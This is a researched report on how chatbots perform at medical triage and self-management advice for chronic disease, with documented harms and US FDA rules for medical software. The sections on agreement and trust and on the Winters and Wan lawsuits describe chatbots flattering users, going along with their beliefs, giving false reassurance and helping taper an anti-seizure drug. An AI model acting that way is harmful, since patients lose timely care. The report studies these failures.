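A chatbot that judges urgency can under-triage, advising less urgent care than a case needs, or over-triage, advising more. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases in January 2026, within days of its launch. They ran each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. For every case, the product, which ran at the time on GPT-5-mini in thinking mode, had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

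ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising a visit within a day or two. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, but never sent them to the emergency department. It was much more accurate for cases of intermediate urgency, at 93% for those that needed a doctor within weeks and 77% for those that needed one within 48 hours.

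The emergency figure is based on only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each presented with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The other five concerned a young man with type 1 diabetes, and all came from the version with laboratory results. In those five, ChatGPT Health recognised the ketoacidosis but treated mild acidosis as if it could wait. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Someone with a long-term condition is more likely to face an emergency like the asthma attack, in which a familiar problem gradually gets worse, than a textbook one.

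Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that nobody talks to a chatbot in the way the original prompt did. It required a single letter from A to D as the answer, banned clarifying questions and limited the model to the information in the message. They reran one version of each of the 60 cases on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under-triage of the same four emergency cases depended heavily on the format.

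| Format | Emergencies under-triaged, six models together |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% |
| Message in a patient's words, free-text answer | 50% |

The answers that made up the 50% all told the patient to get care the same day, and counted as failures only because the correct answer was to go to the emergency department immediately. Many also told the patient to go straight there if a particular sign appeared. In an experiment with a different asthma case, free text helped instead. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option.

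So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often a current chatbot would keep someone away from hospital. The reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health itself is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it. OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. And the advice to "be seen today, or go now if you get worse" is safe only for patients who can tell that they are getting worse.

Dedicated triage software offers a rough comparison. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. These rates cover a mix of patients, most of whom did not have emergencies, so they don't show that the dedicated tools would have handled the asthma case better.

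### What happens when people use the chatbot themselves

Researchers wrote the questions in all of these tests, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had ordinary people write them. In autumn 2024 they gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios describing a person with symptoms at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the NHS website.

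When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care and did worse at naming a relevant condition.

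| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened largely because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

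The second drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and their final lists were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants were acting out scenarios. Someone who has lived with heart failure for ten years may describe a bad night much better than a participant who has only read about one, though she may also be frightened and short of breath. Most of the scenarios also involved identifying a new illness, which is only part of what people with long-term conditions ask about.

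#### Do newer models lose less?

Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users. The first loss, the information users leave out, looks easier to fix because a model can ask for it. Doctors do this too, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an outpatient study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for context more often than older models, which also suggests that this loss can be reduced. But in the insulin experiment by Healey and colleagues, even Claude Opus 5.5 often recommended a correction dose before asking about the last dose.

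The second loss may be harder to fix because it depends on the reader. The nearest evidence from a recent model comes from doctors. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 physicians could use GPT-5.4 on the NOHARM cases. Access improved the physicians' treatment plans, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and they still scored below the best models working alone. If they had added every recommendation the model made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the model's. If trained physicians leave out good advice from a model, patients will probably do so too.

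Companies can cheaply test every new model on simulated patients, but a good result is weak evidence of how the model will do with people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results for each scenario did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

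### Agreement and trust

Language models tend to go along with what the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. In HealthAdvice, when a woman asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o gave advice on sciatica without mentioning that back pain can be a sign of early labour. The same could happen to a man with heart failure who asks how to treat his "chest cold".

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to some cases and a false alarm to others. Where two levels of care were both reasonable, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and most of the new recommendations were still acceptable. In cases with one clear answer, the remarks had no significant effect.

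When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the cases without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time for both asthma and ketoacidosis, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions. Claude was less likely to recommend emergency care when the message included someone else's opinion.

Patients may not be able to tell a good answer from a poor one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters, most of them young, but it fits the NOHARM results, since a layperson is unlikely to notice an omission.

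People don't always follow a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Most of this research measures intentions rather than behaviour, but the review of dedicated triage tools reports that 53% of patients whom one tool classed as emergencies had not visited an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have had good reasons, but even correct advice to go to hospital doesn't guarantee that a patient will go.

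### Where chatbots did better than clinicians

The most favourable study for self-management tested explanations of glucose data. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-5.1 that looks up diabetes guidelines before it answers. They prepared 12 cases, each pairing an invented patient with real readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians and the assistant answered the same questions about these cases. The clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and nobody rated their own.

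The assistant averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. Its lead was largest for empathy and for giving the patient something to act on, and the length of its answers didn't explain the difference. Raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings (0.7%) for the assistant and the same number for the clinicians. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help a patient who wants to understand why her nights have been less steady, or what to ask at her next appointment.

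A patient at home would not have quite the same assistant as the one Guo and colleagues studied. Their software calculated the glucose statistics before the model received them, and a short profile supplied the patient's treatment, habits and worries. Someone who uploads a raw file to an ordinary chatbot relies on it to read the file correctly, and Street's experiments with pump data show that it sometimes doesn't. Guo and colleagues also told the assistant not to recommend doses or changes of medicine, so the low rate of safety concerns in their study doesn't apply to requests for that advice.

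People without medical training also like the chatbots' answers. Lundervold's *DiaGuide-LLM* (2025) collected 1,810 ratings of answers to diabetes questions by GPT-4o and by health professionals. Participants favoured GPT-4o in 46.7% of ratings for knowledge, helpfulness and empathy combined, and the professionals in 23.3%. The margins of error were wide and the differences small in practice. Participants with less education favoured GPT-4o on all three qualities, which suggests that more people can follow its explanations. But participants rated how the answers came across, and nobody checked for this comparison whether the preferred answers were correct.

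The strongest results in diagnosis come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* in October. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents as a panel of doctors. They start with limited information, then ask questions, order tests and debate the possibilities before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO did best when running on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

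Park (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. In practice, specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard, and the comparison didn't include them. More typical cases from American emergency departments are a fairer test of generalists, and on those the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

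EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that these were simulations and did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MAI-DxO could also ask for a scan or a blood test and get the result at once, which no chatbot can do for someone at home at night. A patient with heart failure already has her diagnosis and needs to know whether tonight's breathlessness is different from last week's. Microsoft's design would help her most by asking questions before it answers.

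## What harm to patients has been documented?

There are few records of real people coming to harm after following a chatbot's advice, and most tests so far have used invented patients. The quality of the records varies. Case reports in medical journals come from clinicians who examined the patient. A court filing gives one side's account, though it may reproduce the conversation. Press stories and personal anecdotes are weaker unless documents support them. Blaming a chatbot for an injury requires evidence that its answer led the person to act and that the action caused the harm, and the evidence for one is often much better than for the other.

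### Bromide instead of salt

In August 2025, three University of Washington doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, published the best-known case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, a 60-year-old man who was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he then went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, both symptoms of bromide poisoning.

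The patient told staff that his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first mentioned no medicines or supplements. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), a repost of the journal's text, reports that his chloride reading was 126 mmol/L, well above the normal maximum of 108, although he had spent months avoiding chloride. Many laboratory analysers count bromide as chloride, so the high reading fits the bromide he had been eating.

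There is little doubt that bromide made him ill, but ChatGPT's part is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. ChatGPT's answers vary, so the man may have received a different one. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, and he may have applied a correct statement about cleaning to his food. OpenAI said at the time that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

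The man had no previous medical or psychiatric history, so this isn't a case of chronic disease. But people with heart failure or kidney disease often have to cut down on salt, and could easily ask the same question.

### Care that came late

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, another published case report, describes a patient who had trouble seeing after catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to correct an abnormal rhythm. Ablation can release clots that travel to the brain. The patient had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can be a warning of a stroke. The patient felt relieved by ChatGPT's answers and asked nothing further.

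The doctors who reported the case knew what the patient had asked, and they concluded that ChatGPT would have said yes if asked directly whether impaired vision after an ablation could mean a stroke. The patient didn't know to ask this, much like the parents who don't think to mention the last insulin dose. The phrase "caused by ChatGPT" in the report's title is still too strong, since a physician's answers had also left the patient unsatisfied. The patient used an early version of ChatGPT, with training data that ended in September 2021.

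#### The Winters lawsuit

A lawsuit contains a much fuller record of the chatbot's replies. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, nearly killed him. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes his chats at length. His lawyers chose the extracts, and everything that follows about the case is their allegation, not a court's finding.

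Winters had long-term bowel and prostate conditions and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, about a numb thigh, and it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him supplement doses for morning, midday and evening. According to the complaint, it stopped reminding him to see a professional as he came to rely on it.

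On 8 June 2025 he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to abandon the service. Emergency medics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". He took leave from work and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

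A man asked ChatGPT about a tender groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July, he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the hospital found massive clots in both lungs.

Winters's doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he moved so little, which supports his claim that the advice to stay in the recliner injured him. But they also thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, the clots began before he started resting in the recliner, and the main harm was a delay of about five weeks in finding them. The medics hadn't found them either, and a man who felt faint whenever he stood up would probably have rested a lot without any advice. The reply about his groin is harder to defend, because clots often form in the deep veins of the leg or pelvis, and tenderness there after weeks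 of sitting is a reason to see a doctor that day.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care", as quoted in CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleging bad medical advice*.

### A stopped medicine

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, died in 2026 after tapering off lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, reports that she was lonely, had lost her job, and sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose from 400 mg towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said that this was unsafe and could trigger seizures.

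Her parents sued OpenAI in California on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed the tapering schedule, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

The cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly one in a thousand adults with the condition each year, including some who take their medicine as prescribed. So she could have died without the taper. But uncontrolled convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor, and stopping an effective drug makes them more likely, so a link between the taper and her death is medically plausible, more so than in many disputed drug cases. It is harder to establish whether she would have stopped the drug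 without ChatGPT. Her chat history may settle this, and the message count suggests that it has survived.

Two other lawsuits against OpenAI concern medical advice, but not for a long-term physical illness. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). According to Gizmodo, a toxicology report found that he had probably died from those two drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT had also warned him that mixing Xanax with other sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. In the second lawsuit, the plaintiff complains of advice on treating his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

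None of these cases involves an insulin dose or a diet for kidney disease, although chatbots have made errors with both in tests. A report of an insulin injury may have been published without attracting attention. Such a case would be easy to miss, because low blood sugar is a common emergency in people who take insulin and looks the same whether the dosing error came from a chatbot, a tired patient or a faulty pump.

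### Reported benefits

Stories of patients helped by chatbots deserve the same scrutiny. The two that OpenAI published, about Rich Kaplan's medicines and the sudden vision loss of Ayrin Santoso's mother, are company publicity. Many people would go to hospital for sudden vision loss without a chatbot's advice, so the second story doesn't show that ChatGPT made the difference.

An independent press account is better evidence. In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on Alex, a boy with chronic pain whose mother had taken him to 17 doctors over three years. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which surrounding tissue holds the spinal cord in place so that it stretches as the child grows. A neurosurgeon examined the scans, agreed and operated. The surgeon's confirmation is strong evidence that the diagnosis was correct,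 though another doctor might have reached it without ChatGPT.

| Case | Kind of record | Evidence that the chatbot changed what the person did | Evidence that this changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Published case report | Moderate: the patient's account, no chat log | Strong |
| Late diagnosis after ablation | Published case report | Moderate: the doctors knew the questions | Moderate for the delay, unclear for lasting harm |
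| Winters | Court filing | Fairly strong if the extracts are representative | Moderate: the clots may have come first |
| Wan | Court filing and press | Allegation, with chats that a court could examine | Plausible, untested |
| Alex | Press account | Fairly strong: the mother's account | Strong for the diagnosis |
| Kaplan and Santoso | Company publicity | Weak | Weak |

Successes are probably even less likely than injuries to be recorded. Someone who goes to hospital on a chatbot's advice and recovers has no reason to sue, and her doctors have nothing unusual to publish.

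### Why a short list doesn't mean a low rate

If one in a million of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users were seriously harmed each week, there would be more than 15,000 injuries a year. At one in a billion, there would be about 16. The handful of known cases is consistent with either rate, because nobody knows what share of injuries becomes public.

The law requires makers of regulated devices to collect such cases. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Because suspicion is enough, the complaints from Winters and Wan's parents would probably have triggered reports if ChatGPT were a regulated device. In 2024, a fault in an iPhone app for Tandem's insulin pumps drained the pump batteries, and the FDA's recall notice listed 224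 reported injuries and no deaths. That is far more than all the chatbot cases described here, but the difference doesn't show that the app was more dangerous, because its maker had to report injuries and OpenAI doesn't.

The FDA warns against using its device reports to calculate a rate of harm, because many events go unreported and the number of people using a device is often uncertain. The reports do let regulators notice clusters of similar injuries. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, to regulators but not to a public database.

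Doctors can't fill the gap unless they know that a patient used a chatbot. A routine medical history covers medicines, alcohol and smoking but has no standard question about chatbots, and patients may not mention using one. Even when they do, doctors may not record it. Winters told his hospital doctors that ChatGPT was his main source of medical answers, and one of them wrote that he had "self-diagnosed from the internet". A search for "ChatGPT" would have missed that note, although his occupational therapists did name the chatbot in theirs.

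Journals add further bias because editors prefer unusual cases. Doctors once linked bromide to nearly a tenth of psychiatric admissions, as BOOM notes, but bromide poisoning is now so rare that a single case merits publication. Editors would not be interested in a person with diabetes who takes three units too much insulin and recovers after a glass of juice.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, depends on what journals, courts and reporters have already made public. It groups reports of the same event so that readers don't count one case several times. Its entry for *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes one man's poisoning, is an abridged copy of the journal article and adds no clinical evidence.

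ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking is based on expert judgement about risk, not a count of injuries. In one example, from ECRI's own test, a chatbot approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over the shoulder blade, where it could cause burns. The question was one for a surgical team, and nobody was hurt.

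Better data would have to link the chatbot's advice to patients' outcomes. OpenAI usually doesn't learn what happened to a patient after a conversation, and hospitals rarely see the conversation. But some American users now let ChatGPT read their medical records, so the advice and the outcome can be compared. With those users' consent, OpenAI or an outside researcher could check how often an emergency admission followed a reassuring answer, and how often patients who sought care on the chatbot's advice turned out to need it.

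## Which software does US law treat as a medical device, and what must it prove?

The duty to report injuries applies only to products that meet the legal definition of a device. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any instrument, machine or "similar or related article" intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. Software can qualify because the definition depends on what the product is for. Whether a general chatbot qualifies depends on how regulators establish what its seller intends.

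The FDA applies the definition to each function of a piece of software, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. If an app plays relaxing music and calculates insulin doses, only the insulin calculator is a device.

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists five kinds of software that the Act removed. Software for hospital administration, electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data has little to do with self-management. The other two kinds are closer to what patients ask chatbots for. They are software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and some clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations about diagnosis, prevention or treatment for a particular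 patient. Congress also let the health secretary bring a type of software back under device law, after a public comment period, if it is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

### Decision support for professionals

Clinical decision support software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

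| Criterion | How the FDA reads it |
|---|---|
| The software does not process a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a body-worn sensor | Repeated measurements over time count as a pattern |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | This includes symptoms, test results, guidelines and published studies |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | It should inform the professional's judgement and not replace or direct it |
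| The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it | The professional needs an explanation of the data and method, and enough time to consider it |

The FDA treats the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so under the rule on patterns, software that interprets them is a device even if only a doctor sees the output. A single laboratory glucose result, by contrast, is medical information. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that checks the sensor's readings every 30 minutes for possible hypoglycaemia and notifies the patient's clinician. The agency accepts that single samples and continuous sampling lie on a continuum. Four potassium tests taken months apart would probably count as separate results.

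The FDA also reads "medical image" broadly, including pictures not taken for a medical purpose if software analyses them for one. By that wording, a photograph of a restaurant meal could count as a medical image when software uses it to work out an insulin dose, although the FDA gives no such example.

The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients because the law requires the user to be a health care professional. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care, so a parent who has managed a child's diabetes for ten years doesn't qualify. The agency writes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers, rather than professionals, does "meet the definition of a device".

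As a result, a function's legal status can depend on who uses it. Software that warns a pharmacist about a drug interaction can fall outside the definition. The same software doesn't qualify for this exclusion if a company sells it to people with heart failure who want to know whether they can take ibuprofen. The difference is sensible because a pharmacist is much better placed to notice a wrong answer.

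Software for professionals can still be a device if the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has little time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to follow it without checking, a tendency known as automation bias. For example, the FDA regulates software for clinicians that uses daily measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure to predict when someone with heart failure will need to go into hospital.

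#### Example 28

Example 28 in the FDA's guidance is software that calculates a patient's bolus insulin dose from carbohydrate intake, glucose before the meal and expected physical activity. These are most of the inputs to the formula that patients ask chatbots to work through. The FDA classes the software as a device because its user is not a health care professional and the decision is time-critical. The example doesn't depend on continuous readings, so a calculator that uses one fingerstick result is also a device.

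Companies that sell such calculators do seek clearance. Welldoc (2023) announced its eleventh FDA clearance, for a bolus calculator in its diabetes app BlueStar that uses data from a continuous glucose monitor.

The guidance isn't binding, and a company could argue in court that the FDA reads the law too broadly. That argument would struggle for patient-facing decision support, because the statute itself uses the words "health care professional". A better argument would be that the software doesn't meet the basic definition of a device in section 201(h). Software that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is a device only if its intended use is medical. This second argument would be hopeless for an insulin calculator sold to people with diabetes but much stronger for software that only explains what insulin does.

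### Healthy living with a disease

The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software does not require the user to be a professional, but the software must be unrelated to disease. An app that helps people sleep better or lose weight can qualify. An app for people with type 2 diabetes is less likely to qualify because its purpose is connected to a disease.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, gives such apps another way to avoid regulation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that connect healthy habits with a chronic disease, if the benefit of those habits is widely accepted. It names heart disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes as suitable conditions. One example is software that tracks calories and helps the user follow a healthy eating plan, which may help with "living well with" type 2 diabetes. The policy would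 no longer apply if the maker promised to treat diabetes through diet.

The policy also does not cover a product whose output is meant for treatment decisions, such as medication dosing, the FDA's example. It can therefore cover a carbohydrate estimate of 60 g in a food diary sold for weight control, but not the same estimate in a product sold to help people choose their mealtime insulin, where it is used to set a drug dose.

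To be low risk, a product must not pierce the skin, be implanted, or use a technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type, as it does insulin calculators.

The policy works best when generally healthy advice is also safe for the patient, as it usually is in type 2 diabetes but often isn't when the kidneys are failing. Most people have no reason to restrict potassium, so a diet that does is hard to describe as a healthy lifestyle choice, and an app that planned one would look much more like treatment.

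A wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, describe a reading as abnormal or provide continuing alerts for managing a condition. If a man with heart failure suddenly gained weight, an app could suggest that he see a professional. But if it explained that the gain might be fluid from worsening heart failure, which is what he needs to know, the wellness policy would no longer cover it.

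The guidance is also unclear in places. It rules out products whose labelling or user interface refers to specific diseases, yet several of its examples mention type 2 diabetes. The restriction follows a passage on wearable sensors and is probably meant only for them, although the FDA doesn't limit it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the update doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products and that questions remain about generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce new text or images).

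### Rules the FDA chooses not to enforce

When the FDA leaves a diabetes eating app alone, it is using enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce rules that legally apply. The app may still be a device, and the FDA can change its policy by revising its guidance. Companies have no legal right to keep the current policy. By contrast, software that Congress excluded in the Cures Act isn't a device, and the FDA would generally need an order from the health secretary to regulate it.

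The FDA uses the same approach for a wider group of self-management software. Its *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* says the agency doesn't expect makers to register their software or submit it for review if it helps patients manage a disease "without providing specific treatment suggestions". An app that helps patients record their blood pressure and remember their tablets could fall under this policy, but one that told them to skip tonight's tablet would be making a treatment suggestion.

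Enforcement discretion has a drawback for patients, because the rules the FDA chooses not to enforce can include injury reporting. For low-risk wellness products, the agency doesn't intend to check compliance with that requirement. If people were harmed, the FDA might never receive the reports that would show it had underestimated the risk.

This scheme fits some of the four kinds of request that patients make to chatbots better than others. The table shows how the FDA would probably treat a dedicated product sold directly to patients for each purpose.

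| Kind of request | Example | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | What does a creatinine test measure? | Not a device, or a device the FDA leaves alone |
| Interpreting the person's own data | Is my potassium rising over these four tests? | Probably left alone if the software suggests no treatment |
| Interpreting the person's own data | Why have my glucose sensor readings been less steady at night? | A device, and less certain to be left alone because the software interprets a pattern |
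| Recommending an action | How can I eat well with type 2 diabetes? | Left alone as a wellness product if it is low risk |
| Recommending an action | Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets? | A device on the FDA's reading, though the agency may leave a simple interaction warning alone |
| Recommending an action | How much insulin should I take for this plate? | A regulated device |
| Judging urgency | My glucose is 300 and I'm vomiting. Can it wait? | A device, with enforcement likely for software that assesses emergencies |

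The last row is less settled than the one on insulin. The FDA regulates software that supports urgent decisions, even when doctors use it, but it has not regulated simple symptom questionnaires that only advise people where to seek care. Software that assessed possible ketoacidosis from a patient's readings and symptoms would be much harder to describe as a simple questionnaire.

A patient can ask a chatbot for an explanation, an interpretation of her data and a dose recommendation in one conversation, but if a company sold a separate product for each, US law could treat all three differently.

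### What a device maker has to do

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). All three classes are subject to general controls, which require the maker to register its business, list the device, label it truthfully and report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. The maker also needs a quality system, meaning documented procedures for designing and testing the product, approving changes, and finding and correcting the causes of faults.

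The review a device needs before sale depends mainly on its class. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide clinical evidence. Most class II devices go through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can use a third route, called De Novo.

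According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them through 510(k). On that route, the maker usually shows that its product is about as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker doesn't necessarily have to run a trial showing that patients do better with the product.

These duties continue after clearance. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally needs a new clearance before releasing it. This rule poorly suits AI products that companies update every few months, so Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Changes within the plan need no new submission.

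### UpDoc

The FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin device with a conversational assistant, through this process. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it as a drug dose calculator under number K253281, with the application received on 29 September 2025 and cleared on 23 December.

UpDoc is a prescription-only class II device that people with type 1 diabetes should not use. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first sets the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets, rules for adjusting the dose, and what should happen when glucose is too high or too low. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken by speaking, typing or connecting a glucose meter or sensor. UpDoc applies the clinician's rules to this information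 and returns an instruction.

#### What the language model does

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had clearance for the first software device to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's public documents describe a "Conversation Service", which the company calls the UpDoc Agent, and a separate "Clinical Service", but they don't mention a language model.

At first it was unclear whether the announcement referred to the December clearance. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, raised the possibility of a newer application that the FDA had not yet published. Two law firms have since linked the announcement to the December clearance, Steptoe in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* and McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Steptoe's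 article explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose.

This design removes one of the main dangers of asking a general chatbot for a dose. The clinician sets the rules and the limits, so the language model can't invent a correction factor or exceed the maximum dose. But the model can still give the algorithm wrong information. If a patient says she took 15 units and the software records 50, the algorithm will correctly apply its rules to the wrong number. Innolitics considers this the main risk of using a language model in such a system. The FDA's public summaries don't give an error rate for the conversation.

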